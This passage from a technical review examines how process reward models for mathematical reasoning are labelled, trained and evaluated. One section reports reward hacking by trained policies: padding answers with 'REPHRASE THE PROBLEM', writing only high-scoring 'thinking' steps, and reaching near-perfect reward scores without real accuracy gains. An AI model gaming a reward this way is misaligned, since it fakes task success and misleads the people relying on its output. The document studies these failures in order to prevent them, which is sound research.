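Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the theorem has further conditions. Every policy must eventually reach an end state that it cannot leave and that gives no more reward, and the potential there must be zero. A length limit on solutions satisfies the first condition. Progress as defined above doesn't quite satisfy the second, because the value of the finished solution stays in the sum. If that value is the true outcome $o$, either 0 or 1, the total reward is

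$$o + \alpha(o - p_0) = (1+\alpha)\,o - \alpha p_0.$$

This still ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a trained model supplies the final value, its mistakes about finished solutions remain in the reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any reward outside this form, apart from a rescaling of the original, can lead to a worse policy unless more is known about the problem.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes the case of a program that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Under a potential-based reward, a full circle would have earned no net reward.

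The theorem guarantees that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't cover how fast a learner finds that policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for some learning algorithms the added reward has the same effect as starting from different Q-values. A noisy potential may therefore give the learner a poor starting point without changing which policy is best.

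The guarantee does not fully carry over to Setlur and colleagues' training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the reward that follows it. From step $t$ onward, the progress terms add up to $o - p_{t-1}$. Since $p_{t-1}$ was fixed before the policy wrote step $t$, these terms favour only steps that the outcome alone would favour. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. This gives the policy new information, but label noise can then push it toward worse steps, and so can a prover that favours a route the base policy cannot finish.

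### What happened when teams trained on these rewards

Math-Shepherd gave early evidence that rollout labels could help in reinforcement learning. Its team trained two 7-billion-parameter models with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, using rewards from either a PRM or an ORM. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

| Policy | Test set | Before | With ORM | With PRM |
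|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

The PRM beat the ORM every time, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. These are 2023 models, and the PRM was compared with a trained ORM, not with a direct check of the final answer.

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues reported that automatically labelled PRMs in earlier work had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%. They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on rewards for both outcome and progress. They reported test accuracy more than 6% higher than with outcome rewards alone, using about one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples. The best prover for both models was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which the policies being trained overtook within a few updates.

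They also tried rewarding the prover's success rate instead of its progress, and the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Rephrasing leaves a good prover's success rate high, so the step earned a reward although it achieved nothing. In one example, the policy rephrased a question about choosing 4 people from 25, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better, and perfectly accurate success rates would not have prevented it.

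*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar failure when the training algorithm added up a PRM's step scores. The policy learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper's remedy credits each step with the lowest score from that step onward instead of the sum, and training became more stable. In the example of Mia's change, if the PRM's scores equalled the success rates, steps 1 to 3 would each get 0.2 and padding would gain nothing. The rule is probably sensitive to false negatives, though, since one wrongly low score lowers the credit of every step before it.

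*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, accepts that summed credit is a primary cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and warns that each added reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. Better credit rules don't help if the policy can write text that the PRM overrates. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained on PRM feedback alone reached near-perfect PRM scores while their true accuracy stagnated, and the paper attributes 43% of the reward gains to style. This is a strong reason to keep the final-answer check in the reward whenever the answer is known.

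### Which uses need correctness, and which need success rate

A label should measure whether a step is correct when someone will rely on the reasoning as written. A tutor pointing out a student's first mistake needs this kind of label, and so does a team removing training solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. For these uses, a policy-dependent label is an error whenever it misstates whether the step is correct, even if it measures the completer's success rate perfectly.

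Training a policy to reason soundly also requires judging whether its reasoning is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding final answers teaches models to guess an answer and then verify it, because they get the same reward whether they derived the answer or searched for it. The paper proposes penalising unsound reasoning as well, but does not test this with a training experiment. A success rate could not provide this penalty because it is also based only on final answers.

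Success rate is the right target when a known policy will continue the solution and only the final answer matters. It shows which partial solutions the generator can finish correctly, which helps in choosing what to keep in a beam search or how to divide a fixed number of rollouts. For these uses the label should depend on the policy, and it would be a mistake to estimate it with a completer that behaves differently from the generator. Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone can also use success rates, preferably by adding progress, the change in success rate from one step to the next, to the outcome reward. In that case, a completer that differs from the policy being trained can help.

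## How often do rollout labels disagree with human judgement?

In published tests on mathematics problems, rollout labels have disagreed with human labels on anywhere from 14% of steps to 56% of solutions. Most of that range comes from differences in how each team counted disagreements.

| Check | Human labels | Unit counted | Completers | *K* | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 160 steps from GSM8K | Step | LLaMA2-70B | 4 | 14% |
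| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 50 problems from PRM800K | Step | Four, from 7 to 72 billion parameters | 8 | 15–22% |
| Xie and colleagues | Part of the PRM800K test set | Step | Seven, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Not stated | 34–39% |
| Ding and colleagues | ProcessBench | Solution | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8 | 51.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | ProcessBench | Solution | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 56.2% |

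### Agreement step by step

Math-Shepherd compares hard labels with its own human labels for 160 steps from the GSM8K training set. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 completer matched 86% of the human labels. Those from a 13-billion-parameter completer matched 85%, a difference of about two steps. Older automatic methods, which check whether a step matches or follows from a line of a reference solution, matched 61% to 76%. The paper calls its labels high-quality and concludes that they correlate strongly with human annotation, but its evidence is this accuracy and a cross-entropy loss, not a correlation coefficient.

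The 86% agreement is probably higher than rollout labels would usually achieve, because GSM8K problems are easy and the completer had trained on an expanded version of the same questions. The sample is also small, at 160 steps. The 95% margin of error is about five points either way if the steps are independent, and wider if several came from the same solution. The paper doesn't report how many of the steps humans labelled correct, so readers can't tell how much better the rollouts did than a rule that calls every step correct.

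Labelling every step correct is a hard rule to beat on some datasets. Wang, Liu and colleagues drew eight rollouts per step on 50 random PRM800K problems and got accuracies of 78.2% to 84.7% across four completers. By their count, 76% of steps in PRM800K as a whole are good, 12% are neutral and 12% are bad. Labelling every step correct would therefore agree with the human labels 88% of the time if neutral steps count as correct, and 86% if they are left out. Both figures are higher than any of the four completers achieved. The 50 problems may have had a different mix, but an accuracy of about 80% on data like this is weak evidence that rollouts can find errors.

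Xie and colleagues got much lower figures from the same dataset. They tested seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family on a subset of the PRM800K test set, and hard-label accuracy ranged from 0.610 to 0.665. They give *K* = 8 for their training labels but no separate value for this test. They conclude from their paper's opening figure that rollout labels deviate significantly from human ones, regardless of the completer's capability or the number of rollouts. A large completer-dependent bias would produce this result, since more rollouts reduce only the sampling error.

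### Does a stronger completer label better?

Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a completer that is better at mathematics does not necessarily produce better labels. The general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.549, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and no instruction tuning had 0.698. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over single steps, which differs from the ProcessBench F1.

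Accuracy and F1 together show what kind of mistakes each completer made. Let $e$ be the share of steps with a wrong label, and $h$ the share of all steps that belong to the class F1 looks for and have the right label. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + e}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{F_1\, e}{2(1 - F_1)}.$$

The class in question seems to be the incorrect steps. Xie and colleagues also report both measures after a correction that can only change labels from 1 to 0, and $h$ rises for every completer. If $h$ counted correct steps labelled 1, the correction could not raise it. On this reading, the last two columns below follow from the published figures, as percentages of all steps in the test.

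| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Incorrect steps labelled 0 | Correct steps labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 40 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 37 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 34 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 21 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 24 | 37 |
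| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 22 | 41 |

The 32-billion-parameter general model caught about half as many errors as the small mathematics model but wrongly rejected far fewer correct steps. This would happen if it repaired mistakes in the steps it was given and seldom made its own. Size isn't the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter general model shows the same pattern. The mathematics models differ from the general ones in both training and size, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

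The table also implies that at least 40% of the steps are incorrect, because correctly flagged errors can't outnumber actual errors. By the same reasoning, at least 41% are correct. Giving every step the more common label would therefore be right at most 60% of the time. The best completers were right 66.5% of the time, which is not much higher.

Larger completers did better in other tests. On the PRM800K sample used by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the two models with about 7 billion parameters scored 78.2% and 80.1%, and the two with 70 and 72 billion scored 84.7% and 83.4%. Math-Shepherd also found that larger completers gave soft labels closer to the human ones.

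The proportion of correct steps in each dataset could explain much of this conflict. If half the steps in Xie and colleagues' test are incorrect, their largest model accurately labels 81% of correct steps and 45% of incorrect ones, while the 1.5-billion-parameter base model accurately labels 51% and 80%. At the same rates, on data where 88% of steps are correct, the large model would accurately label 77% of all steps and the small one 55%. The large model would then seem to be a much better labeller, even though it misses more than half the errors.

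A stronger completer is therefore better at approving correct steps, but not necessarily at finding wrong ones. When few steps in the data are wrong, accuracy mostly measures the first ability. Someone choosing a completer should look at the two error rates separately, especially the false positive rate if the PRM is meant to detect mistakes.

### First errors placed too early or too late

In their ProcessBench test, Ding and colleagues measured noise per solution. They took the first step with a hard label of 0 as the predicted first error, and called a solution clean only if this position exactly matched the one humans had marked. By this standard, 51.8% of solutions labelled by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct were noisy, as were 56.2% of those labelled by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

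About 35% of the solutions in ProcessBench are error-free, so a labeller that never reported an error would be wrong on the other 65%. The rollout labels' error rate was 13 percentage points lower than that with the Qwen model and 9 points lower with the Llama model.

Ding and colleagues sort the noisy labels into underestimates of the solution, which place the first error earlier than the human label does, and overestimates, which place it later. They treat an error-free solution as having its first error at infinity, so a label is an underestimate if the rollouts flag any step of an error-free solution, and an overestimate if they flag nothing in a flawed one.

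An early label therefore comes from a false negative, and a late label from a false positive. This fits the earlier finding that early labels cluster on questions the completer rarely solves and that, at least for the Qwen model, late labels cluster on questions the completer usually solves.

Ding and colleagues found that some solutions in which the rollouts detected no error did contain one. The share was significantly lower where the completer's success rate on the question was at least 0.75 than where it was lower. The likely reason is that fewer solutions to easy questions contain a mistake in the first place, which outweighs the fact that a completer should more often reach the right answer despite a mistake when the question is easy. If 5% of the solutions to an easy question are flawed and the rollouts miss every flaw, only 5% of the apparently clean solutions are flawed. If 60% of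 the solutions to a hard question are flawed and the rollouts miss a third of those, 20 flawed solutions in every 100 appear clean. Even if all 40 correct solutions also appear clean, a third of the apparently clean solutions are flawed.

On questions with a high success rate, when the rollout labels placed an error at the wrong step, that step was usually too late. Small misses were more common than large ones, so the labels were often roughly right about where the error began, even when they were wrong by exact match.

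Flawed correct-answer solutions are a particular difficulty. Their last step always gets a hard label of 1, and a completer that simply follows the text will usually reach the same answer from earlier steps too. The human annotations that Zheng and colleagues collected show how common these solutions are in ProcessBench:

| Part | Solutions with a correct answer | Share of these with a wrong step |
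|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

The last figure matches the Qwen model's noise rate only by coincidence. The benchmark contains 521 such solutions, or 15% of the total. If every one passed the rollout check, these solutions would account for 15 of the Qwen model's 51.8 points of noise. Ding and colleagues list such solutions as a type of noise that rollouts cannot handle effectively.

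### Why the percentages are not comparable

The error rate per solution will normally be higher than the rate per step, because one wrong label is enough to make a solution count as noisy. If each step label is correct with probability 0.86, the agreement that Math-Shepherd found, and labelling mistakes are independent, then an error-free solution with five steps gets five correct labels with probability 0.86⁵ = 0.47. So 53% of such solutions would count as noisy, and 74% of those with nine steps would. Labels with 86% agreement per step could therefore have about the same error rate per solution as the Qwen model's labels in Ding and colleagues' test.

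Real mistakes are not independent, so the conversion is less severe. A completer that cannot solve a question is likely to mislabel several correct steps in the same solution. Five such mistakes count five times in a step-by-step comparison but only once in a comparison of whole solutions.

The problems also differ. Math-Shepherd's steps all come from grade-school problems, while more than half of the ProcessBench solutions are to olympiad-level problems. Solutions in the olympiad-level parts average between seven and nine steps, compared with about five on GSM8K. In a longer solution, a completer has more chances to fail after a correct step, and there are more steps to mislabel.

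Agreement also depends on how a solution is divided into steps, since fewer, longer steps would make an exact match easier without improving the rollouts. Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct re-divide the solutions they collected into logically complete steps because the original line breaks were too inconsistent.

For these reasons, the range from 14% to 56% cannot be read as a trend over time or as uncertainty around one true error rate. It would be more useful to report the false positive and false negative rates separately, for a named completer and a given difficulty.

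### What human labels can settle

People also disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. The ProcessBench annotators were hesitant without reference solutions, so Zheng and colleagues provided them. Even then, the first three annotators often disagreed. The figures below cover only the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

| Part | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, error-free solutions |
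|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts usually agree that a solution is sound, but on hard problems they often disagree about which step a bad one fails at. Requiring rollouts to pick the same step as the human annotator is therefore a strict test, and some of the disagreements it counts as noise are cases where another careful person might also have chosen a different step.

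Human inconsistency explains little of the noise. Going by the agreement figures, about 14% of individual annotations differed from the final human label, compared with 51.8% for the better of the two completers. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because their own votes decided the final label and the team discarded solutions on which they could not agree, but the gap is too wide for this to change the conclusion.

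Some disagreements arise because human annotators and rollouts apply different standards. The ProcessBench instructions count a missing condition or justification as an error, even if everything written is true. Rollouts are unlikely to catch this, since a completer can continue from an unjustified but true claim and reach the right answer. Whether such a label is a false positive depends on how much justification a step needs, which can't be determined from the final answer.

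Human labels are most reliable for steps that make definite claims, such as a sum or a line of algebra, in solutions short enough to check completely. They are less useful for steps after the first error, because whether those steps count as correct depends on a convention. They are also less useful for PRM800K's neutral steps, which a tester has to count as correct, count as wrong or drop. Human labels also cannot show whether a rollout label accurately measures the completer's success rate.

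### Outside mathematics

No study from 2026 seems to compare uncorrected rollout labels with human step labels in other subjects. Recent work comes close in several ways, and some of it could supply the missing reference labels.

*LSR-Ben* (2026) is a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning in which three annotators marked the first wrong step of each solution and its error type. The team discarded about 15% of the data during annotation, including solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators found no error. The benchmark is meant for evaluating trained PRMs, but someone could run a completer on its solutions to repeat Ding and colleagues' test.

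Medicine needs such a test more urgently, because developers already use rollout labels there. *MedPRMBench* (2026) describes an earlier system, MedS³, that adapted the tree-search version of the method to clinical questions and trained a PRM on the results. The benchmark tests whether PRMs can detect errors in medical reasoning, so a poor score could come from the labels, the model or the training.

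*PRO-Step* (2026) did check its training labels, but they came from a judge model, QwQ-32B, rather than from rollouts. Its PRM scores the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering. Manual labels agreed with the judge's 84% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 also relabelled 500 samples under the same rules. Agreement between the two models, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which made up 10% of the sample. *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to the subjectivity of judging whether a passage adds new and useful information. Human annotators might well have the same difficulty. If so, a test of rollout labels on such steps would first need a clearer definition of a correct step.

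*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* estimates label noise from rollout counts, without human labels. It treats a hard label of 1 as unreliable if the success rate behind it is probably below a chosen threshold, so a label based on one success in eight rollouts is more suspect than one based on seven. This method can identify labels that are 1 because of a lucky rollout, but it cannot identify a wrong step that the completer repairs nearly every time, because the rollout counts look the same as for a correct step.

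## What happens to a reward model trained on these labels?

A PRM trained on rollout labels learns to predict those labels. If a certain kind of step usually gets the wrong label, the PRM learns the wrong label, and more training data makes it repeat the mistake more reliably.

### What cross-entropy training converges to

Take one partial solution, and suppose the training set contained it many times, each time with a fresh set of rollouts. Call the average of its labels $m$. If the PRM gives the partial solution's last step a score of $r$, the average cross-entropy loss and its derivative are

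$$L(r) = -m\log r - (1-m)\log(1-r), \qquad L'(r) = -\frac{m}{r} + \frac{1-m}{1-r}.$$

The derivative is zero only at $r = m$, where the loss is lowest. Squared error is also lowest there. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score therefore converges to the expected label given the partial solution. For hard labels, this is $m = 1-(1-p_t)^K$. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* gives the same expression for the probability of a positive label.

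In the earlier example, the completer succeeds from the correct step with probability 0.1 and recovers from the incorrect step with probability 0.2. With eight rollouts, training pushes the PRM's score towards 0.57 for the correct step and 0.83 for the incorrect one. Because the incorrect step scores higher, no threshold can accept the correct step and reject the incorrect one.

More data of the same kind makes the incorrect step more likely to score higher than the correct one. With one hard label per step, the incorrect step scores higher 36% of the time, the correct step scores higher 10% of the time, and the two tie otherwise. With a hundred labels per step, the average is usually within about 0.05 of 0.57 for the correct step and 0.83 for the incorrect step, so the incorrect step almost always scores higher.

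Real training sets seldom contain the same partial solution twice, so a PRM has to average over steps that look alike to it. Suppose a share $g$ of the steps in such a group are correct, and the labels have a false negative rate of $f_-$ and a false positive rate of $f_+$. The average label in the group is

$$m = (1-f_-)\,g + f_+(1-g) = f_+ + (1-f_--f_+)\,g.$$

If the two error rates were the same in every group and added up to less than 1, this noise would do little harm. With a false negative rate of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.3, scores would run from 0.3 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1, but groups with a higher share of correct steps would still score higher. A developer could correct for the narrower range by moving the threshold.

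The error rates of rollout labels vary with problem difficulty. Suppose only 30% of the steps in one group are correct, but the problems are easy and the completer still reaches the right answer after 80% of the wrong steps. If it never fails after a correct step, the average label is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86. In another group, 90% of the steps are correct, but the problems are hard. With a false negative rate of 0.4 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the average label is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. A PRM that fits both groups well will give higher scores on average to the first group, even though most of its steps are wrong.

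### Early overfitting

When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on uncleaned rollout labels, it quickly overfitted to noisy samples. They limited training to one pass through the data because further passes led to rapid overfitting, particularly on automatic labels. The model also overfitted to human labels, but more slowly.

Repeated passes over the training data let a model memorise individual labels. A PRM that memorised its hard labels would score each training step near 0 or 1, whatever the step's expected label, so it would also learn the sampling error that averaging normally removes.

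Memorisation is less likely within a single pass over the training set, although the set included many similar solutions to the same 7,500 problems. The completer's bias may matter more at that stage. The PRM starts from a model that can already do a good deal of mathematics, and training may gradually shift it from judging correctness to predicting when the completer succeeds.

Developers might not notice this from the usual validation loss, because held-out rollout labels contain the same bias as the training labels. The loss can keep falling while the PRM gets worse at finding errors, so developers need at least a small set of human-labelled solutions to decide when to stop training.

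### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on rollout, judge and human labels and tested them all in the same way. They labelled one set of 860,000 samples twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once with a language model as judge. They prompted the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check each solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error. They also trained PRMs on the human labels in PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's published rollout labels.

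| Labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same 860,000 samples | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human-labelled PRM led by 10 points on ProcessBench with less than a third of the data, but the last three rows rank in the reverse order on best-of-8.

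Zhang and colleagues' rollout data gave a much better ProcessBench score than Math-Shepherd's, which they take as a sign that more data still helps. But the two sets also differ in their problems, generators and completers. Their larger set of 3 million samples is a better test because they built it in nearly the same way as the 860,000. A PRM trained on its hard labels scored 40.2, only 0.1 points more than with the smaller set. The convergence argument predicts this result once a PRM has learned the expected labels.

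The results for each part of ProcessBench show where the rollout-trained PRM fails. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on flawed solutions and the second is accuracy on error-free ones.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Judge, 860,000 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
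| Human, 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels had the highest F1 of the three, at 74.0, against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's labels. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained PRM reported an error in 59% of the solutions that had none. False negatives, which are common on hard problems, would have this effect because they train the PRM to give correct steps low scores. The false alarms probably also lower its accuracy on flawed solutions, because they can come before the real error.

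The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data failed in the opposite way. On OlympiadBench it accepted 93.8% of the error-free solutions but located the first error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. The low rate of false alarms is somewhat surprising, because Math-Shepherd's completer was weak. One possible reason is that the weak generators behind Math-Shepherd's data made cruder mistakes than the ones in ProcessBench, so the PRM never learned to recognise subtle errors. Whatever the reason, knowing only that a PRM was trained on rollout labels isn't enough to predict which kind of mistake it will make.

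### How much of the difference comes from the labels?

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the cleanest, because both labelled the same solutions to the same problems. Training on the judge's labels gave an F1 6.4 points higher than training on the rollout labels. This supports using a strong judge, but not judges in general. The judge here scores 61.2 on ProcessBench when it assesses the solutions itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores only 19.9 as a judge, according to Ding and colleagues, so its labels would probably have trained a worse PRM than rollouts did.

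The human-labelled PRM scored another 10 points higher than the judge-labelled one, but here the solutions differed as well as the labels. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, and OpenAI's team chose solutions with convincing mistakes for its labellers. Training on such mistakes might help a PRM find errors even if the labels were no more accurate than the judge's. However, the human-labelled PRM also did best on the olympiad-level parts, although it wasn't trained on problems from those sources. Zhang and colleagues report only one run per training set, so small differences could be due to chance.

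*The Weakest Link Tells It All* comes closer to isolating the effect of false positives with a controlled experiment. It trained PRMs using only a label for each whole solution. In a balanced version of PRM800K, it replaced 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones labelled correct. ProcessBench F1 tended to fall as the share of flawed replacements rose, but the paper describes its method as robust to this noise. The experiment did not use rollout labels, and it left out false negatives, which seem to have caused much of the trouble on OlympiadBench.

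### Why best-of-*N* hides the damage

Best-of-*N* accuracy can be the same for PRMs that differ greatly in how well they find errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, trained with Math-Shepherd's method, and the PRM trained on PRM800K both reached 64.9% on best-of-8, but their ProcessBench F1 scores were 26.6 and 56.5, respectively.

One reason is that best-of-*N* compares solutions to the same problem. If a PRM scores every solution to a hard problem too low, all *N* scores drop by about the same amount and the choice between them hardly changes. ProcessBench applies one threshold to all problems, so the same bias makes the PRM flag correct steps as errors.

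Another reason is that best-of-*N* rewards a PRM for accepting solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps, and may penalize one that rejects them. In Zhang and colleagues' human check of correct-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 5.1% had a process error on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

Suppose only one of eight solutions to a problem reaches the right answer. At the OlympiadBench rate, that solution is flawed with probability 0.274. A PRM that caught every error would then see eight flawed solutions, and if it chose among them at random it would be right one time in eight. Its expected accuracy on such problems would be

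$$0.726 + \frac{0.274}{8} = 0.76,$$

while a model that ignored the reasoning but always recognised the right answer would score 1. If two of the eight solutions had the right answer and their flaws were independent, the strict PRM would score 0.94. The penalty is therefore largest on problems the generator rarely solves.

The exact share of flawed solutions depends on what counts as a flaw. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators counted conceptual errors and jumps over essential steps, but could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. Under that rule, the arithmetic-sequence solution with 108 + 30*d* might have passed. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used Gemini-2.5-Pro to draft a list of ways that flawed reasoning reaches a right answer, based on 680 solutions to 170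 questions. Human annotators then checked each solution and described the flaws that the list had missed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how often PRMs detect such flaws, using the 521 flawed correct-answer solutions in ProcessBench.

| Labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | Flaws detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 64.3 | 3.8% |
| Rollouts, 860,000 | 65.9 | 22.2% |
| Judge, 860,000 | 65.3 | 26.2% |
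| Human, 264,000 | 64.9 | 38.2% |

They point out that the two measures move in opposite directions and conclude that the rollout-trained PRM's best-of-8 result is inflated. The measures do move in opposite directions across the last three rows, but the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data is the worst on both, so poor error detection doesn't guarantee a good best-of-8 score.

The detection rates are also less precise than they look, because they average the four parts of ProcessBench equally even though GSM8K contributes only 7 of the 521 cases and Omni-MATH contributes 259. Detecting one more GSM8K case would raise a PRM's average by 3.6 points, which is nearly the whole gap between training on rollout labels and training on judge labels. If every case counts equally, the rate for the PRM trained on human labels is about 33% instead of 38%, still far above the 4% for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's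 data.

The same mismatch between ProcessBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy appears when a model acts as a judge without any PRM training. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, scored 71.5 on ProcessBench as a judge but reached only 65.3% on best-of-8 when it picked the solution with the largest share of approved steps. The rollout-trained PRM scored 40.1 on ProcessBench but reached a slightly higher 65.9% on best-of-8. Shares of approved steps often produce ties, which may explain part of the judge's weak result. When the same judge compared solutions in pairs, it reached 67.6%.

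### How much do the best-of-*N* differences mean?

The three label types are only one point apart on best-of-8, and none of the PRMs in the comparison beat majority voting, which reached 66.2%. About 0.7 of the one-point gap between rollout and human labels comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math, where the rollout-labelled PRM scored 41.9% and the human-labelled PRM scored 37.1%, a difference of 13 out of 272 problems. On OlympiadBench, the human-labelled PRM was slightly ahead.

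The ranking also changes with the setup. With 64 solutions per problem and somewhat different benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report 55.2% for the PRM trained on human labels and 54.9% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data, both below majority voting at 56.3%.

Ding and colleagues reran best-of-8 for many released PRMs on four benchmarks. With solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the human-labelled PRM reached 69.3%, majority voting 68.7% and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data 68.3%. They also tested solutions from a weaker generator, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which leaves more room for selection because majority voting reaches only 53.2% while pass@8 is 65.0%. With this generator, the human-labelled PRM reached 56.3% and Math-PSA-7B, trained on about 1.4 million samples with rollout labels, reached 56.0%. The two RLHFlow PRMs did no better than majority voting.

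Ding and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the two tests to the fact that a rollout label depends only on whether the final answer is right. The label therefore carries a strong signal about the solution as a whole but a weak one about where an error is. This explanation fits most of the results, and it suggests that a rollout-trained PRM can be a reasonable choice for selecting answers even if it is a poor one for checking reasoning.

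### Which step's score should count?

Zhang and colleagues multiply the step scores to get the best-of-8 figures in their main comparison. This makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. But a success rate already includes the chance of every later mistake, so multiplying success rates counts the same risk several times.

Suppose a completer gets each remaining step right with probability 0.8 and never repairs a mistake, and a PRM reproduces its success rates. The steps of a correct five-step solution then score 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, and the product of these scores is 0.11. Now take a three-step solution with an error in its last step. If the PRM only partly detects the error and scores the steps 0.64, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.15, so ranking solutions by product picks the wrong one. Ranking by lowest score picks the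 correct solution here, but it would pick the wrong one if the PRM scored the faulty step 0.45 instead of 0.3. Ranking by last score picks the correct solution in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three rules on the same eight solutions per problem. The figures are best-of-8 accuracies.

| Labels | Lowest score | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
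| Rollouts, 860,000 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Rollouts, 3 million | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Judge, 860,000 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Human, 264,000 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

Ranking responses by their last step's score worked best for all three rollout-trained PRMs, and it raised two of them above majority voting. For PRMs trained on judge or human labels, ranking by the lowest step score worked best. With the lowest score, the PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples is 1.5 points behind the PRMs trained on the other two label types, but with the last score it is 1.4 to 2 points ahead. A best-of-*N* comparison that ranks responses the same way for every PRM can therefore favour one kind of label.

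The product sometimes works better than the last score. Three PRMs that other teams had trained with Math-Shepherd's method, including the original, did better with the product by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data also did slightly better with the product on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator, at 69.5% against 69.3%. Developers therefore have reason to test the rules on their own generator.

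Zhang and colleagues also recorded where each PRM gave its lowest score, because that step largely decides a solution's rank under the product and lowest-score rules. Across eleven PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step in 9.1% to 54.6% of solutions, and the share exceeded 40% for four of the PRMs. The last step usually contains the final answer, so they conclude that some PRMs tuned for best-of-*N* have shifted towards scoring outcomes.

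This drift does not vary consistently with the type of label. The share was 44.5% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM, 9.8% for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same data, and 26.8% for the one trained on human labels. If the lowest score fell on a random step, the share would range from 20% for five-step solutions to 11% for nine-step solutions. The base model and training details seem to matter at least as much as the labels.

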